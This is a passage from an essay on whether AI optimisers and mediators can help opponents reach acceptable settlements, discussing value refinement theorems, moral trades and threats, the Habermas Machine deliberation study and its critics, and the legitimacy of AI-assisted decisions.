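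An experiment could at least show how much a model's persuasiveness depends on the side it takes. Researchers could randomly divide undecided residents into two halves and have the same model argue to one half for a road through the neighbourhood and to the other for a road around it. If it moved both halves equally far in opposite directions, its success with either would not be evidence that the route it argued for was right. If the arguments for one route worked much better, they might be stronger, or they might appeal to a prejudice that most residents shared. Researchers could make the second explanation less likely by asking residents to accept or reject each step of an argument before they learned which route it favoured.

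## Searching for settlements that opponents can accept

Residents who disagree about what a home is worth may still find a road they can all accept. This is the most modest claim for optimisation, because the computer only has to find an option that meets each side's own standard, without working out who is right. This is a form of satisficing (looking for an option that is good enough) in which several parties set the standards.

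### Adding options to the list

Suppose the town's taxpayers will accept any road that costs the town at most £40 million, and the people in its path will accept any road that forces nobody to move. Neither original plan meets both conditions, so the planners work out some variations.

| Plan | Cost to the town | Households forced to move |
|---|---|---|
| Through the neighbourhood | £30 million | 60 |
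| Around it | £48 million | 0 |
| Through, along a disused railway | £37 million | 12 |
| Around, with two lanes instead of four | £38 million | 0 |
| Around, with a toll for lorries | £39 million | 0 |

The last two plans pass, and nobody has had to agree on how much money a home is worth. A resident who thinks no sum could justify an eviction can accept either plan.

The two sides had been arguing about "the road around" as if it were a single plan. Six routes, four widths, five tolls and three payment schedules would give 360 plans, which a computer could check in a moment. If each side would accept one plan in ten, and their judgements were unrelated, about one in a hundred, or three or four of the 360, would suit both. But if each side rejects every plan the other would accept, even a search through millions of plans won't find a settlement.

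A search can also produce a settlement by moving part of the cost to people who took no part in the talks, as the toll does with hauliers. And people have a reason to misstate their limits. Taxpayers willing to pay £45 million may say their limit is £40 million to get a better deal, and if both sides do this, the search may find no settlement when several exist.

### The orange

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. They can divide it or fight over it, and any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other. Then they discover that the arborist wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind for pastries, so each can have everything they care about.

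London and Mohseni call this value refinement. A person splits an option into more specific versions and works out how much she values each. Suppose Carla rates a skiing holiday at 6 out of 10 without having thought about where to go. She then considers two destinations, and rates a quiet village at 8 and a busy resort at 4. Her original 6 was a fair average if she was equally likely to end up in either, but now she can choose the village.

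By the basic theorem, refining a person's best option has positive expected value if her present rating of it equals the average rating she expects to reach after reflection, and if she thinks the versions of it might differ in value. The theorem also assumes that reflection takes no effort and that she can choose between the versions. If Carla would have ended up in the village anyway, she gains little. London and Mohseni show that when reflection takes effort and brings diminishing gains, a person should continue as long as the next distinction is worth more than the effort.

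Another theorem covers a person torn between two values, such as honesty and compassion, who doesn't know how to weigh them. Refinement may reveal a version of one option that is best on both values, so she no longer needs to weigh them. According to the theorem, if she gives some chance to such discoveries, she has some chance of making one. London and Mohseni call this condition mild, but the conclusion adds little to it and doesn't show how large the chance is.

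They then consider opponents in games with two players and two moves each, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. One player splits a move into two versions, each of which may turn out better or worse than expected for either player. When both players prefer the same version, the other version is no longer used. London and Mohseni conclude that the players' combined payoff, which was zero before the split, becomes positive on average, provided the players settle on the best stable outcome available.

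As stated, the theorem requires only that the surprises for the two players are not perfectly opposed, but its proof also assumes that good news for one player doesn't tend to be bad news for the other, and that neither version looks more promising at the start. The combined payoff can also rise while one player loses. The theorem does not apply to games such as chess, where the rules allow only one side to win.

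The last result concerns a bargaining rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. Suppose the seeds hold 80 per cent of the orange's value for the arborist, and the rind holds 80 per cent for the baker. Half an orange is worth 0.5 to each of them, but if the arborist takes all the seeds and the baker all the rind, each gets 0.8. If both valued the seeds equally, separating them from the rind would be no better than halving the orange. People therefore have the most to gain from a deal when they want very different things.

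London and Mohseni conclude that both sides should expect to gain. Their proof relies on the claim that extra options never leave either side worse off under Nash's rule, which is not true in general. Suppose the best deal gives each side 0.75, a product of about 0.56, and a new option would give one side 1 and the other 0.7. The product rises to 0.7, so the rule picks the new option, and the second side drops from 0.75 to 0.7. The theorem may still hold in the symmetrical case it covers, but a negotiator can't assume that every new option will help both sides.

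### Trades between moral views

Opponents can also trade across issues. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both think the world has improved, though neither has changed the other's mind.

They expect the largest gains in the distant future. Suppose most people want a good society of a familiar kind, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. If there were 1,000 galaxies and the minority valued them equally, it would get 99.9 per cent of what it wanted, and the majority would have all the room it needed. People with different values can sometimes share the same resources as well. Those who care only about bliss and those who care mainly about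 wisdom might build one society whose members are both blissful and wise.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI could make such deals easier to find and negotiate, and could enforce them through contracts that nobody can break. But they expect deals to bring only small gains when both sides always want more resources and each has a very particular use for them. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. If Annie and Bob both value worship above everything else but worship different gods, no act of worship will satisfy both, and each might strike a better bargain with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

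### Threats and power

Whether a deal is acceptable depends on what will happen without one, and people can change that deliberately. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a large number of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob would prefer a world without Alice whatever he decides, because the animals may suffer if he refuses, and if he gives in, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless.

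Nash's rule rewards credible threats. Suppose two groups are dividing a budget of 100 and will get nothing if the talks fail. The rule gives each group 50. If one group can credibly threaten to inflict a loss of 40 on the other if the talks fail, the rule gives 70 to the group making the threat and 30 to the other.

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value, because on many moral views terrible things count for more than good things of the same size. They doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. People who hold the correct moral view, if there is one, may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people who do.

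They also worry that if only a few people hold power, the trades will reflect only those people's values. Majority rule is risky too, because a majority may ban something it has little interest in but a minority values highly.

The town has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the council will demolish all 60 homes unless the residents sign a plan by Friday, they may well sign one that evicts 20 households. Their signatures would show that they prefer 20 evictions to 60, but not that they consider the plan fair.

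### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of AI as a mediator, with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. The researchers named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

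Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predictions using a voting rule that near-identical statements can't distort, and showed the group the top statements. The members ranked them, wrote criticisms of the winner, and then ranked revised statements. Each question took about 15 minutes, and the members never spoke to one another.

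In 75 of the groups, a sixth participant acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the others preferred. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals, and the comparison left out the round of criticism.

The discussions also changed some minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, as if one person in every five groups had changed sides. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not rise among 372 other participants who only read and rated one another's opinions. But an exploratory analysis found a similar rise when a human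 mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the use of a machine.

On average, 29 per cent of a divided group held the minority view. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. Members still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people, who discussed nine national issues over three weeks. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The sessions included no expert evidence, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on an inaccurate statement.

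People can evidently accept a common text without changing their views. In 60 per cent of the discussions, participants reported that their view had not changed, yet two-thirds of the time they chose the group's statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. But they were only endorsing a paragraph that did not affect their homes or taxes, and nobody had to keep to its terms after an election.

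### Criticisms and later systems

Independent researchers do not appear to have published a replication, so the main results rest on the developers' own experiments. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a reply by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect that participants trusted the machine partly because they misunderstood how it worked. People who think the machine is objective may accept a statement from it that they would have questioned from a person. Researchers could test this by explaining the machine's training and ranking method to half of the groups.

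Other critics object to the aim of the Habermas Machine, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports two of their arguments. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system's target, training data and voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Volpe objects that Habermas himself did not want people to structure deliberation around reaching consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic debate. The Habermas Machine gives people little chance to form such relationships, because they communicate only with the machine.

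*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by the system's developers, considers how to include many more people. Statements generated to win approval from thousands may be short and bland, and nobody could easily check whether they represented everyone. One remedy is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find a statement for each table, and combine the tables in stages, with residents able to inspect the statements at every stage. The essay also warns that the model may predict rankings less accurately for people who don't write in standard English, which would be like giving them a confusing ballot.

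*Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator doesn't save participants much work, because they still have to read, write and come back. It explores letting an AI representative deliberate for each person. The finding stated in the title of *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) is a reason for caution. If the same happened in disputes about values, the representatives might announce a settlement that the people they represent would reject.

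Two other projects use AI to guide people rather than to find a settlement for them. *Agora* (2026) uses AI characters to teach users how to find consensus. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments, with 5,000 participants in total, in which a chatbot prompted people to set out the arguments for their own positions. This moderated extreme views on gun restrictions related to mental health more than reflective writing did. People with moderate views may find it easier to negotiate, but they can still disagree about what the law should be.

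### Asking which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, looked for agreement on the values behind people's opinions. In their experiment, a chatbot questioned a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive requests for advice, including the one about the Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot turned each person's answers into a short description of a value, called a "values card".

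One card was about encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another was about helping her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Participants then saw pairs of cards and judged which value was wiser in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", in which each link runs from one value to another that participants considered wiser. Developers could then train a system to follow the values ranked wisest, though the experiment did not include this step.

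Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often rose to the top even though nobody had identified those people as experts. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a promising sign that the method finds wisdom. It shows that participants admired something in those values, but they may have been responding to a vivid personal story. Judgements about which value is wiser can also form a cycle, as majority votes can, in which case no value is the wisest.

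The abortion question also helped the method succeed, because a good adviser can both encourage the girl to decide for herself and suggest that she talk to her grandmother. People on both sides can then see their values in the same reply. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their approach is not well suited to situations where one side can win only if the other loses.

### Optimiser and mediator

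People have to state the goal and the weights before an AI can start optimising. If the AI mediates instead, it proposes a settlement, people object, and it tries again, so they can discover what they want along the way, as the arborist and the baker did.

The Habermas Machine may use much the same mathematics as an optimiser. It also maximises a score, predicted approval, which is a proxy for a settlement that people will keep to. "The town should treat residents fairly and spend public money wisely" would win nearly everyone's approval but leave the route undecided. People's main protection against such results is the chance to read the draft and reject it. If a developer removed that step and published whatever the model predicted people would like, the system would be optimising rather than mediating.

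### Questions that cannot be split

Whether the state may execute murderers is a yes-or-no question, unlike the design of a road. Refining the options can still help some of the people who disagree about it. Someone who supports the death penalty because she fears that murderers will be released might accept life imprisonment without parole, but someone who believes that the worst murderers deserve to die will not. If one side is satisfied only when the state executes nobody, and the other only when it executes the worst murderers, no law can satisfy both, however detailed. London and Mohseni's theorem about dilemmas excludes this case because there is no chance of finding an option that is best on both values.

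Time limits and exceptions may make abortion law look easier to compromise on than it is. A person who believes that abortion is killing from conception onwards will see a 12-week limit as permission to kill for 12 weeks. She might vote for it over a 24-week limit, then immediately start campaigning against it. Such a compromise is a truce, which may be worth having but lasts only as long as neither side can win outright.

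Letting each region choose its own law doesn't satisfy an opponent of abortion who cares about abortions in the next region as much as in her own. Both sides might agree on other measures, such as more help for poor parents, which could reduce the number of abortions, but they would still disagree about whether to permit abortion.

A mediator can at least show where the disagreement lies. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that common ground may be a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which then becomes the topic of further talks. But courts need a law to apply in the meantime. If the talks fail, the existing law stays in force, so whoever prefers it has less reason to compromise.

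### Whether people have reason to accept the result

Somebody then has to decide, and the losers may ask why they should accept a decision that an AI system helped to make. The philosophers Schuster and Kilov object that people who reasonably disagree with its output may have neither an epistemic reason to accept it (evidence that it is probably right) nor a political one (a reason to go along with it even if it is wrong, such as having had a fair say).

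Suppose a company's system recommends the road through the neighbourhood. A resident who disagrees has no epistemic reason to give way if nobody can show that the system judges moral questions better than she does. Losing a referendum would give her a political reason to accept the result, because she would have had an equal vote and could try to reverse it. The company's system gave her no vote, so she has no such reason here. Evidence that most users liked the recommendation wouldn't give her one, because she was not among them.

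One reply appeals to consent. If the residents agree beforehand to let a machine mediator draft a plan and then vote on it themselves, the mediator needs no more authority than a clerk who drafts a bill. But whoever drafts the options influences the result, and people who misunderstand the mediator, as Cohen and Kugelberg fear some will, have not fully consented to it. The residents' consent also doesn't bind people who took no part, such as the hauliers. And someone who regards abortion as murder may refuse in advance any procedure that could permit it.

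A right of appeal gives the losers another reason to accept a result. A resident could show a human panel that the system had misread her opinion or left out her street, and the panel could order a new draft. Appeals work well for mistakes like these. But if she objects that the plan gives too little weight to homes, the panel will itself have to weigh homes against money, and its members may disagree as much as the town does.

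People may also accept a result more readily if they can change it later. This favours decisions that are easy to undo. The town can widen a two-lane road in ten years' time, whereas demolishing a neighbourhood is permanent. Similarly, a country can reverse a suspension of the death penalty, but not an execution. With abortion, both sides think the other's law does irreversible harm while it is in force, so being able to revise the law doesn't give them a neutral starting point.
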